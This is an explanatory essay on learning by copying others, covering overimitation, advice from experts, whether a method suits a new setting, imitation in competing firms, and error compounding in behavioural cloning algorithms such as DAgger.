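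The children copied the needless step far more often than 62 other children used it when solving the puzzles alone. Those who had done best in training copied it just as much as the rest. Many still copied it after the experimenter said the study was over and hurriedly asked them to check whether the toy was back inside. In a further experiment, he warned 29 new children that he might do something silly and told them to leave it out, but they still copied him about as often.

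Lyons and colleagues concluded that children take an adult's deliberate actions as evidence of how an object works, and so come to believe the needless step is necessary. Most children who had seen the adult turn part of a puzzle by an awkward handle still turned it but found an easier grip, which supports this conclusion. Children also copied much less when the needless action was on a separate object that didn't touch the one holding the toy, so the action could hardly have affected it. That comparison involved only 29 children. The test of the warning also involved only 29, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

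Other researchers put more weight on social motives. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* describes one account, in which children copy needless actions because they want to belong to a group and be like the person they are watching. In another account, which Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) explain, children think they are learning a norm, so they believe that everyone ought to do the action and that leaving it out is a mistake. A child can clink glasses before drinking, for example, without believing that it affects the drink.

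Each explanation has trouble with some of the evidence. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, point out that children may keep copying a needless step, even after seeing a quicker solution, if the person who showed them the step stays in the room. A mistaken belief about the box doesn't explain this. But children also copy actions on the box much more often than actions away from it, such as clapping, and it is unclear why a wish to be liked would produce this difference.

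Schleihauf and Hoehl's own experiment suggests that both kinds of explanation are right, at different moments. They tested 89 children, mostly aged five, in Germany. Some children saw one adult tear up another's drawing while a third comforted the victim. Then either the aggressor or the comforter showed them a slow way to get a marble out of a clear box, which included needless steps. Children copied these steps about equally from both. After the other adult showed them a quick way, they copied the needless steps less. Copying stayed higher than among children who had seen no demonstration only if the comforter had shown the slow way and the aggressor the quick one. So children may copy without much thought at first, and let their feelings about people influence them once they know there is a choice.

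Adults also copy needless actions. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports a high level of overimitation in both children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults copy needless actions with tools even more faithfully than preschool children. In most of these tasks, a needless step takes a few seconds and the copier has seen only a few demonstrations, so it makes sense to copy the step in case the reward depends on it. The habit becomes a problem when someone repeats a slow method for years without trying to shorten it.

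### Improving a device without understanding it

An experiment in Lille, which Maxime Derex and three colleagues reported in 2019, suggests that people can improve a device quite well without knowing the reasons it works. The device was a wheel that rolled one metre down a sloping track. Players could move a weight along each of its four spokes. Weights near the axle make the wheel easier to set spinning, while a centre of mass that starts high and to one side gives it a better initial push.

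The players formed chains of five, and each player had five attempts. All but the first in each chain could see the previous player's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed on a player's last attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first player to 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible speed was about 154. Afterwards, players predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. First players got 4.6 pairs right on average, and fifth players got 4.5.

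In another 14 chains, players could also pass on a written theory, which made no clear difference to speed. Of the 56 players who received a theory, 32 got one that mentioned a single factor and only six got one that mentioned both. Those 32 tended to understand the factor in their theory better than players who had received no theory, but the other factor worse. They had tried a narrower range of wheels, which is probably why they learned less about the other factor.

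A team in Lyon questioned the finding that understanding had not improved. One member recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that the test had offered three answers for each pair, and the third, "no difference", was always wrong. Players who expected each answer to be right about equally often might have chosen it a third of the time, which would lower everyone's score and could hide an improvement. When the team rebuilt the wheel, removed that option and asked more questions, they found that understanding rose along with speed.

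Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheel speed rose again, and scores on the test rose slightly. Players' written theories improved from the first to the fourth player in a chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels, but test scores were unrelated to either. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test was a poor measure because it asked people to compare wheels when they had only practised building them. Their scoring of the theories also has a weakness, because players had to complete the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when..." and could earn marks by describing a successful wheel without knowing why it was fast.

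The three teams disagree about how much the players understood, but wheels approached the maximum speed in all three experiments. Olivier Morin, one of the critics of the cassava example, said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that "learners do not tinker at random". Players in Lille avoided adjustments that would have made the wheel worse in every respect. In a later study by the Lyon researchers, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, chains improved even when players received incomplete or degraded information, which suggests that players filled some of the gaps by reasoning.

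The most useful lesson for a copier may be that people can make a good design without correctly explaining why it works. If a successful grower's practice conflicts with his theory, the practice is usually safer to copy, because his harvests have tested it. His theory can still suggest what to vary next. But the wheel experiment gave players an exact result within seconds, while a farmer who gets one harvest a year has far fewer chances to correct a wrong explanation.

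### Asking for advice

The newcomer could also ask the grower what to do. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested how well this works in *Tips From the Top*, a series of studies with 8,693 participants. In the game they used, players had 60 seconds to find as many words as possible in a grid of 16 letters (Young, 2022, *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*). People got better with practice, so the game involved some skill that advice could improve.

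In the first study, most of the more than 1,000 participants wanted advice from the top performers. In the next, players wrote advice after six rounds and rated how helpful it would be. The best players thought theirs was the best, but it helped new players no more than other players' advice did. The new players also rated it as the best, although nobody had told them how well their advisers had played. The researchers traced the new players' ratings to the larger number of separate suggestions in the top performers' advice.

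The extra suggestions may not have helped because people could follow only one at a time. If so, the advice might have been more useful to someone with weeks to practise, which the studies did not test. The results also concern only advice on how to do something. A successful investor who can't teach anyone to invest may still be worth listening to about what to buy, as Young notes, provided that the success was not mostly luck.

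Skilled people may also be unable to describe what they do. Practice makes many actions automatic, so people may stop noticing them. To turn left, a cyclist first steers slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean to the left. Most cyclists do this without knowing it, so they would leave it out of any instructions they gave. An experienced grower might water less when the leaves change colour slightly, but tell the newcomer only that he waters "when it needs it".

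People sometimes give the wrong explanation for what they do. Henrich's example is the Naskapi hunters of Labrador, who used to heat a caribou's shoulder bone over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. The cracks were probably random, and Henrich suggests that this randomness helped the hunters, because caribou could have learned to avoid them if they kept returning to places where they had recently found the animals. A newcomer who asked why they used the bone would hear that it shows where the caribou are. If he tested that claim and found it false, he might give up the ritual and lose the benefit of hunting at random. Henrich's explanation is plausible, but only a comparison of catches with and without the ritual could show whether it helped.

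Watching a skilled person work and asking about particular decisions as they come up is usually better than asking for general rules. Asking a grower "Why are you leaving that plant?" may bring out a cue that the grower would never have thought to mention. A newcomer who can take in only one suggestion can ask which one the grower would keep.

### Copying first, then leaving things out

Once a copied method works, the newcomer can look for steps to drop. Whether he should try dropping a step depends on how much effort the step takes, how likely it is to matter, how much harm leaving it out would do and how soon he would notice that harm.

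Suppose a step costs him 1 a season, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that it matters. If it does matter, leaving it out loses him 20 a season until he notices and puts it back. He plans to farm for ten more seasons, so keeping the step would cost him 10 in total.

| Seasons before he would notice harm | Expected cost of dropping the step | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 10 |
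| 5 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 10 |

If the harm would show within a season, dropping the step is clearly worth trying. If it would take five seasons or more to show, he should keep the step, even though it is probably useless. The table applies only if he can undo the harm by restoring the step. Nerve damage may be permanent, so the case for keeping a doubtful step in food preparation is even stronger.

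He should normally drop one step at a time. If he drops four and the harvest fails, he won't know which one he needed. Testing every combination of ten steps would take 1,024 trials, while leaving out each in turn takes ten. Once he finds that he can do without a step, he should keep leaving it out while he tests the next. Suppose he dries his maize in the sun and also mixes it with ash, and either is enough to keep out weevils. If he skips each in turn while keeping the other, both will look useless, and he will lose the maize when he skips both. If he instead gives up the ash first and then tries skipping the drying, weevils will get in and he will learn that he needs one of the two.

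He will learn little from comparing one plot with the step and one without, because the difference may be due to luck, just as it may be when he compares two crops. If he divides his field into many plots, he can make several comparisons in one season, as long as the plots don't share the same luck.

Some steps have a purpose that you can't learn from the harvest. The grower may start planting on a Tuesday because his neighbours come to help that day, and a newcomer who starts on a Thursday may have to plant alone. Before dropping a habit that seems to do nothing for the crop, the newcomer should find out whether anyone else relies on it.

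When harm would take many years to appear, a copier may still be able to test a step safely by measuring something that changes sooner. A Tukanoan cook could not have learned from taste or from her family's health whether the two-day wait made the bread safer. Dufour and her colleagues could find out in days by measuring the cyanide, without anyone eating the bread.

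## Checking that what worked for someone else will work here

A newcomer can copy a skilled pineapple grower in every detail and still lose money. The newcomer may not have three grown sons to help with planting, as the grower does, or may have a field that floods when the grower's drains well. Or the grower may have earned so much because nobody else nearby sold pineapple, which stops being true once the newcomer sells it too. In all of these cases the grower succeeded through skill, so the newcomer would not have foreseen the loss by allowing for luck.

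### A method that suits its finder

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Beware of Other-Optimizing* that people greatly overestimate how well they can improve other people's lives with methods that improved their own. He imagines someone who reads nineteen web pages of enthusiastic advice about productivity, dieting or saving money. Most of it seems silly to the reader, and the two tips he tries fail. When a twentieth method works, the reader decides he has found the right way and urges it on a friend. But the nineteen writers had also found something that worked for them. The reader should have concluded that people differ in what works for them, and that the twentieth method happens to suit him.

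The finder's success is still some evidence that the method will work for his friend. Suppose one method in a hundred works for everyone, and each of the others works for 5% of people. A method picked at random then has about a 6% chance of working for the friend. Once a method has worked for the finder, the chance that it works for everyone rises from 1% to 17%, and the chance that it will work for the friend rises to 21%. It is more than three times as likely to work as a random method, but it will probably still fail. If a second person tries it and also succeeds, the friend's chance rises to 81%, but only if the friend would have heard about the second attempt even if it had failed.

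Advice can seem better than it is because it comes from a friend. A friend on the board of Yudkowsky's institute told him that he didn't need a pay rise to keep up with inflation, because he could save on food with an online coupon service. Yudkowsky's girlfriend tried the service and gave up after a couple of weeks. He would have ignored the same tip on a blog, and later realised that hearing it from a friend didn't make it more likely to work for him. He worries most about advisers who have power over the person they advise. If their method takes some willpower and fails, they may blame the person's laziness and start applying pressure.

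Yudkowsky argues from his own experience and offers no data. He also admits that "different things work for different people" is a convenient excuse for bad advice. Someone who uses that phrase should be able to explain which people the method fails for, and why. Until somebody can, he recommends accepting it when people say a method didn't work for them.

### What a beginner can't afford

Some behavior is harmless for people who have already succeeded but harmful for beginners. One example is countersignalling, which means showing high status by doing something people usually associate with low status. People know that an executive who cycles to work could drive, but they may assume that a pizza-shop worker who cycles can't afford a car. Rob Henderson, in *Be Wary of Imitating High-Status People Who Can Afford to Countersignal*, gives the example of a bestselling author who never promotes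 his own books. He seems modest, and his readers spread the word for him. An unknown author who does the same seems shy or unserious and stays unknown.

The problem also arises when nobody is trying to signal anything. Say a rich farmer stores his harvest for a few months, hoping for a better price. In four years out of five the price rises by 30%, and in the fifth it falls by half, so he gains 14% on average. A beginner who copies him but has to repay a loan worth 70% of his harvest would be unable to repay it in one year out of five, and might lose his farm.

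Henderson advises beginners to copy people who are only slightly ahead of them, but his evidence is a handful of anecdotes. Such people were recently in the beginner's position, but they have shorter records, so luck may explain more of their lead, and some of them will never get any further. To combine a longer record with relevant experience, a beginner could ask a very successful person what he did at the same stage. Henderson got this kind of answer when he asked an author with a million followers about writing online. Someone at that stage now can say whether the same approach still works.

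### Looking alike and facing the same problem

Copiers often can't see another person's circumstances, so they look for someone who seems similar. The pineapple farmers in Ghana gave more weight to results from farmers about as wealthy as themselves. This is sensible if people who seem similar also face the same problem. Faessler (2024), in *Cultural Evolution and Social Learning*, describes an experiment, run with Charles Efferson, that tested whether people notice when those who seem similar face a different problem.

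The experiment had 133 participants in Lausanne, most of them students. In each of 90 rounds they divided 100 tokens between two projects. One project doubled the tokens put into it and the other halved them. Everyone belonged to a "circle" or "triangle" group, and the better project for one group was always the worse one for the other. Twenty-four participants learned from their own results. The other 109 were copiers, who saw how the most successful of the learners in one group had divided their tokens. Copiers also knew the chance that the better project for that group was also the better one for them. This chance was 90% for some copiers, 50% for others and 10% for the rest.

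At 90%, a copier should follow a successful member of her own group and do the opposite of a successful member of the other group. At 10%, she should do the reverse. At 50%, she learns nothing from the successful person's choice. The table, calculated from Faessler's estimates, shows how many more tokens copiers put into a project when the successful person had put in all 100 rather than none.

| Chance of sharing own group's best project | Successful person in own group | Successful person in other group |
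|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91 more | 78 fewer |
| 50% | 20 more | 3 more |
| 10% | 63 fewer | 43 more |

Copiers often used a successful person as an example of what not to do, so they weren't following success blindly. But they responded least when they should have copied someone from the other group. Earnings could range from 50 to 200 points a round, and copiers earned about 35 fewer at 10% than at 90%, although the information was equally useful in both cases. Only about 36 copiers faced each chance, so the exact size of this gap is uncertain. Faessler concludes that people had no built-in preference for following successful people or their own group. But the 20 extra tokens at 50% suggest that they leaned slightly towards successful members of their own group, even when this could not help them.

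*What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space* similarly reports that people who could follow a majority did especially well when they conformed to people who were reliably similar to them. But learning only from similar people leaves the learner with less information, as Smaldino and Pérez Velilla point out. A newcomer whose field lies on the dry side of a hill may learn more from a stranger who farms there than from a cousin on the wet side.

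### Where a neighbour's success is informative

Sometimes a neighbour's success doesn't help predict what the copier will find. *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging* (Wu, Deffner and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people copy less when this is the case. In Berlin, 128 people searched for rewards in the video game Minecraft, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups of four. Each field had 400 blocks, and a quarter of them hid a reward. When a player broke a block that held a reward, anyone looking in that direction saw a blue splash. In some rounds the rewards lay in clusters, so there were probably more near a splash. In other rounds they were scattered at random, so a splash gave no information about the neighbouring blocks.

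Wu and colleagues first simulated the game. Simulated players who moved towards successful players did best when rewards were clustered, and those who ignored everyone else did best when rewards were random. Players who moved towards others regardless of success did badly in both cases.

The real players adjusted in the right direction, following each other more when rewards were clustered and actively keeping their distance when rewards were random. Wu and colleagues fitted a model that predicted which block a player would break next. On the model's scale, a successful player's position had an effect of 1.0 on this choice with clustered rewards and 0.29 with random ones. Unsuccessful players' positions had no detectable effect in either case. When rewards were clustered, players relied more on successful players the longer they had gone without a reward, and those who did this more strongly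 tended to score higher.

The pull of 0.29 is small but reliably above zero, so people copied a little even where copying was useless. Wu and colleagues suggest that the habit may be hard to unlearn, or that people saw patterns in random rewards. The experimenters also told players which kind of field they were in and let them practise on both. Farmers rarely have that help, so they have to work out which kind of field they have. One farm's success is a good sign for the farm next door only if neighbouring farms usually do about equally well with that crop, rather than one thriving while the next fails.

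### Comparing only like with like

People can allow for different conditions by comparing themselves only with others who faced the same ones. *Context-based Imitation and the Evolution of Behavioral Rules* (Urbano Arellano and Wang, 2023) works out what happens to a large population when everyone does this. Suppose farmers rent a different field each year, and each field is equally likely to be clay, loam or sand. After the harvest, each farmer compares his results with those of a random farmer who had the same soil. If the other farmer did better, the first farmer plants that farmer's crop the next year, whatever soil he gets.

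| | Clay | Loam | Sand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop A | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2.33 |
| Crop B | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 |

When farmers compare only harvests from the same soil, crop A wins on two of the three soils and takes over the village, although crop B has the higher average. If they ignored the soil, B would win five of the nine equally likely comparisons and take over instead. So comparing like with like can make things worse. Here it has the same flaw as "imitate if better", because farmers count how often a crop wins and ignore by how much.

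The farmers would do better to plant B on clay and A on the other soils, for an average of 4. They miss this because they copy the crop without considering the conditions in which it did well. A farmer who always works the same clay field should plant B, even though the village prefers A.

In general, the population settles on a single practice if and only if that practice beats every alternative one against one. One practice beats another when the conditions in which it does better are, taken together, more common than those in which the other does better. Voting theorists call an option that beats every alternative in this way a Condorcet winner.

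Urbano Arellano and Wang apply this to beliefs about risk, where copying can spread overconfidence. Suppose each farm has its own weather, and it rains in 60% of seasons. Farmers can buy contracts that pay out if it rains, or if it stays dry, at prices that match the true chances. They put more money on whichever they think is more likely. A farmer with the correct belief ends up with 1 in every season. A farmer who thinks it rains 90% of the time ends up with 1.5 after rain and 0.25 after a dry season. His average is also 1, with far more risk, but he does better than the first farmer in 60% of seasons, so his belief spreads. When there are only two possible outcomes, the belief that takes over the village is the available one that puts the highest probability on the more common outcome, so the correct belief wins only if nobody overestimates that probability.

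With three outcomes, the village may never settle. The numbers in this example come from Urbano Arellano and Wang, who use income levels instead of weather.

| | Dry | Normal | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Belief A | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Belief B | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Belief C | 45% | 20% | 35% |

The farmer who gave the highest probability to the weather that occurred does best. Belief A therefore beats belief B in dry and normal seasons, which make up 75% of seasons. B beats C in normal and wet seasons (58%), and C beats A in dry and wet ones (67%). When most farmers hold A, C spreads. B then replaces C, A replaces B, and the cycle starts again. In each cycle, the farmers come closer to full agreement before they switch to the next belief. Adding some farmers with the correct belief would not make the village settle on one belief, because C beats the correct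 belief in dry and wet seasons.

Correct beliefs do win in some conditions. Suppose 30% of seasons are dry, 40% normal and 30% wet. Pessimists believe the figures are 50%, 30% and 20%, and optimists believe they are 20%, 30% and 50%. The correct belief beats each of the others in 70% of seasons. More generally, the correct belief wins if the beliefs can be ranked from most pessimistic to most optimistic and every mistaken belief underestimates the chance of the middle outcome.

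The farmers in this mathematical model remember nothing from earlier seasons. A farmer who kept records would see that the man who expects rain 90% of the time earns no more on average and sometimes loses most of his money. It would also help if farmers responded to the size of the difference in earnings, as they do in proportional imitation. They would then settle on the practice with the highest average, which between the two crops is B. However, which practice has the highest average can depend on the scale used to measure earnings. In the rain example, the two beliefs tie if farmers compare amounts of money, but the correct belief wins if they compare the logarithms of those amounts, which give more weight to heavy losses.

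### When copying a rival makes everyone poorer

In the Minecraft game with clustered rewards, players who had been close to others tended to earn less 9 to 20 seconds later, probably because they had jointly used up the nearby rewards. Groups did no better overall than people searching alone, even after Wu and colleagues accounted for groups using up rewards faster. The players were competing for the same rewards, so copying left less to gain.

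Competition between two firms shows this more precisely. Suppose they sell the same product at a price of 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total number of units they make, and each unit costs 10 to make. When both make 30, the price is 40 and each earns 30 × (40 − 10) = 900. Neither firm can earn more by changing its own output while the other stays at 30. Economists call this the Cournot equilibrium.

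Now one firm tries making 36. The price falls to 34, and the firm earns 36 × 24 = 864, which is less than before. But its rival earns only 30 × 24 = 720. If the rival copies whoever earned more, it will also make 36, and both will earn 648. The table shows two more increases.

| First firm makes | Second firm makes | Price | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
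| 36 | 30 | 34 | 864 | 720 |
| 36 | 36 | 28 | 648 | 648 |
| 40 | 36 | 24 | 560 | 504 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 45 | 40 | 15 | 225 | 200 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each increase in output lowers the profit of the firm that makes it, but lowers its rival's profit more. Both firms get the same margin on each unit, so whichever sells more earns more, as long as the price is above 10. The larger output therefore always looks like the better choice, and by copying it the firms reduce their profits from 900 each to zero. Their customers benefit because the price falls from 40 to 10.

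Both firms then keep making 45. If one cuts its output to 40, the price rises to 15 and the firm earns 200 instead of nothing. But its rival, still making 45, earns 225, so the first firm copies the rival and goes back to 45. If it raises its output to 50 instead, it loses 250 while its rival loses 225, so it goes back to 45 again.

In 1997 the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved this in general for identical firms that copy the most profitable output of the previous period and occasionally choose an output at random. As the random choices become rarer, the firms spend nearly all their time at the output where the price equals the cost of making one more unit.

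The result depends heavily on whom the firms copy. Suppose there are many towns, each with two such firms, and each firm copies firms in the same position in other towns. A firm that raises its output from 30 to 36 compares its 864 with its counterparts' 900 and goes back to 30. If instead all the firms make 36 and earn 648, a firm that cuts its output to 27 will earn 729. Its counterparts will copy the cut, and further changes of this kind lead to 30 each. A firm can learn from a counterpart's profit what it could earn by doing the same against its own rival. It can't learn this from its rival's profit, because the rival earned that against a different competitor, the firm itself.

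Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, proved that both results hold for a wide range of copying rules. Schlag's work on imitation had predicted the Cournot equilibrium for games like this, while Vega-Redondo's had predicted zero profit. In the journal version, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) attribute the disagreement mainly to whom people observe and less to how they copy.

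They then tested the theory on 162 people in Bonn, who played a three-firm version of the game for 60 rounds. Each player kept one of three positions throughout but met new rivals every round. Players chose among five actions, each standing for a different output, and knew only that their payoff depended on their own action and those of two others. After each round, some saw the actions and profits of their two rivals, some saw those of the two players in the same position in other groups, and some saw both. Each player would earn 900 at the Cournot equilibrium and nothing at Vega-Redondo's outcome. The table shows average profits over the last 30 rounds, and those of simulated players who copied the best result they could see but chose at random 20% of the time.

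| What players saw | Real players | Simulated copiers |
|---|---|---|
| Others in the same position | 805 | 855 |
| Both | 691 | 591 |
| Their rivals | 605 | 205 |

Profits were about the same under all three conditions in the first round. By the second half of the game, they differed in the order the theory predicts, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But players who watched their rivals still earned well above zero. Most people copied only some of the time, and about 10% copied almost all the time. Eight of the 54 players who saw only their rivals worked out roughly how the payoffs depended on everyone's actions. One player who worked this out complained of trying to get everyone to choose the smallest output while the others kept choosing the largest.

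People also copied more when they saw their rivals, which was the condition where copying did the most harm. Their choices were consistent with copying the best result in view, or with staying put, 59% of the time in that condition and 48% when they saw others in the same position. This is surprising because players didn't know all three positions had the same payoffs, so copying someone in their own position should have seemed safer. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to copy those they compete with directly, since this stops them falling behind.

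Vega-Redondo's theorem also assumes that the firms are identical. If the firm that makes 36 pays 200 more in rent than its rival, it earns 664 against the rival's 720, so it will copy its rival's smaller output. The title of a later paper by Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) calls the outcome "theoretically fragile but behaviorally robust".

### Questions to ask before copying

A newcomer who wants to copy a successful grower can start by asking him what he would do now if he had the newcomer's land, savings and family. His answer will often differ from what he does on his own farm. It may also reveal help he takes for granted, such as a brother who owns a lorry.

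A newcomer can ask whether anyone has tried the method in similar conditions, and whether it failed for any of them. One failure on the same soil may be more informative than several successes on different soil. If nobody has tried it there, the newcomer can find out what the method needs and check for that directly. For example, digging a hole after heavy rain shows whether a field drains, and is much cheaper than planting pineapple there to find out. Engineers who train machines to copy experts face a similar problem, since a machine may fail in situations that the recordings of the expert don't include.

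The newcomer should also ask whether the method raised the grower's own earnings or only put him ahead of his competitors. The firm that moved from 30 to 36 looked successful next to its rival, but its own earnings fell from 900 to 864. The grower's earnings before and after the change are better evidence than his lead over competitors, as are the results of people in the same position in another district.

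Finally, would the method still pay if everyone who could see it copied it? Suppose a town spends 600 a week on pineapples however many growers supply it, and each grower has weekly costs of 100. A single grower earns 500, three earn 100 each, and six earn nothing. If the growers sell to an exporter who buys any amount at a fixed price, each grower's earnings don't depend on how many neighbours join in. A newcomer can learn a good deal about his soil and his own skill from a small trial on part of his field, but almost nothing about what he will earn after his neighbours have seen it succeed and copied it.

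## Practising copied behaviour without compounding its errors

A newcomer who has checked that a method suits his land still has to carry it out week after week. He has only seen a successful grower pull small weeds, because a good grower never lets them get tall. If the newcomer falls behind, he will have a field of tall weeds, which he has never seen the grower deal with.

Engineers face the same problem with behavioural cloning, in which a program (the "learner") learns from recordings of what a demonstrator (the "expert") saw and did at each moment. An early example was ALVINN, which steered a converted Chevrolet van. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) reported that ALVINN learned in under five minutes by watching a human driver's reactions, and could then drive on several kinds of road at up to 20 miles per hour.

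A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so a recording of his driving contains almost no examples of steering back from the edge. Interactive Systems Labs' *Lecture ALVINN* describes two ways to address this. The driver could switch the learning off, steer off course, then switch it back on so that the program could learn from his return. This took a lot of time, was unreliable and could be dangerous in traffic. Engineers could also shift and rotate the camera images so that the van seemed to be at many different angles to the road.

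Recording more good driving doesn't solve the problem. The Register (2018) described a program from the self-driving car company Waymo that had learned from the equivalent of 30 million examples. It responded properly to stop signs and traffic lights, but it often got stuck behind parked cars or crashed into them. It also drove badly when testers nudged it off its path or put it close to a collision, possibly because it had never seen such situations in training. This gap between training and use is called distribution shift, and in behavioural cloning the learner's own mistakes cause much of it.

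### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps, and a learner that is on course has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each one. If it recovers at once, it will spend an average of one step off course. If it can't recover, its first mistake spoils every later step too. The chance that it has made a mistake by step *t* is 1 − 0.99^*t*, and adding this up over all 100 steps gives an average of about 37 steps off course.

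| Steps in the job | Steps off course if it recovers at once | Steps off course if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 |

When the job doubles from 10 steps to 20, the loss without recovery almost quadruples, because the learner has twice as many chances to go wrong and each mistake spoils about twice as many steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a general limit of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert met, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, then the learner's total loss over *T* steps is at most *T*²ε higher than the expert's. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.01%, the limit is 1, and a learner that never recovers would lose about 0.5.

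Better recovery can help much more than greater accuracy. In the 100-step job, halving the chance of a mistake would reduce the time off course from 37 steps to about 22. If the learner still made mistakes at the original rate but each one took it off course for only five steps, it would spend just under five steps off course in total.

### Letting the learner make the mistakes

One way to teach recovery is to let the learner go wrong and have the expert correct it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert first does the task, and the learner trains on the recording, as in ordinary cloning. Then the learner does the task, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action he would have taken. The engineers add these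 labels to the first recording, retrain the learner on all the data, and have it try again. After several rounds, the pooled data cover the situations that the learner's own habits lead to.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart racing game whose track floats in space. A program trained only on a human player's laps kept falling off. Extra laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. A program trained with DAgger, using about 1,000 new images per round, almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never after fifteen.

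In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A learner trained on its recordings often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there. Learners trained with DAgger also got stuck in the early rounds, but they received the expert's labels for those situations and learned to get out of them.

DAgger helped less in a task where a mistake did little to change what came next. A program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue. Training it with the correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%.

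The benefit also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most *uT*ε. With 100 steps, a 1% chance of error and a *u* of 5, this limit is 5. But if even the expert couldn't recover from a mistake, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is *T*²ε again.

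DAgger requires a lot of work from the expert, who has to stay available for round after round. In the kart game, he had to label about 15,000 images before the program stopped falling off the track. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), he has to say whether he agrees with what the learner did in each situation and, if not, what it should have done. A competent person rarely gets into some of these situations, so the expert may have to guess.

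Correcting a moving machine is also difficult. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that repeatedly switching control between learner and expert can make the machine oscillate, which makes it hard for the expert to correct. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over and gives control back once the machine is safe. Some situations are too dangerous even for that. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained program would get into.

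### Copying a sign of the action

A learner can match an expert's recorded actions closely and still misunderstand what the expert was responding to. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to drive from recordings showing the road and the dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well because a driver who has started braking usually continues for a while. When the program drives, the light stays off until the program brakes, so the program doesn't brake for a pedestrian. They call this causal confusion because the program treats an effect of braking as its cause.

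Suppose a recording of a driver contains 1,000 moments, and the driver brakes five times for 20 moments each. A program that repeats whatever the driver did a moment earlier will be wrong only at the ten moments when the driver starts or stops braking, so it matches the recording 99% of the time. When it drives by itself, it will never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes repeating the last action as a widespread form of causal confusion.

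Extra information can make a learner worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which programs learned to drive in a realistic video game. Programs that could see the car's earlier path predicted the recorded driving better than those that couldn't. But they drove only about half as far (145 against 269 on the study's scale) and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in distance is stronger evidence.

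To remedy this, De Haan and colleagues trained one program that could use or ignore any combination of clues, then let it try different combinations and keep the one that earned the most reward. In two simple control tasks, a few dozen attempts recovered most of the performance lost to the misleading clue. DAgger could achieve similar results, but needed hundreds of labels from the expert in one task and tens of thousands in the other. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs no further labels. It identifies some of the misleading clues by starting runs in different situations.

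To detect causal confusion, somebody has to watch the learner do the task on its own. Checking the learner against more recordings of the expert won't reveal it, because the misleading clue also predicts the expert's actions in those recordings.

### What the expert knows and the learner can't see

Sometimes the recording doesn't include the real reason for an action. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns, while the learner has only pictures. The learner can still imitate the driver if the pictures contain enough to work out what the driver would do. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact test for whether imitation is possible in such cases, based on a diagram of what affects what.

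Not knowing an expert's reasons can do a lot of harm if the learner mistakes its own guesses for the expert's knowledge. Suppose a grower waters his fast-draining fields every morning and never waters his slow-draining ones, and half of his fields are of each kind. A program learns to copy him from recordings that don't include the soil type. In every recording, he does the same thing each morning, so the program learns to repeat whatever was done the morning before. On the first morning in a new field, it has to guess whether to water. It then repeats that guess as if someone who knew the soil had made it. A wrong first guess makes it wrong every morning, so over 100 mornings it makes 50 mistakes on average.

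A program that practised while the grower corrected it could learn to water on the first morning and stop if water was still standing on the ground the next day. It would then be wrong once in each slow-draining field and never in the others. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) similarly reports that learners that practised under correction and remembered what had happened so far could eventually match the expert's average performance, while those that learned only from the expert's recordings struggled. This result holds only if the learner can work out the hidden fact from what happens and can recover from its early mistakes.

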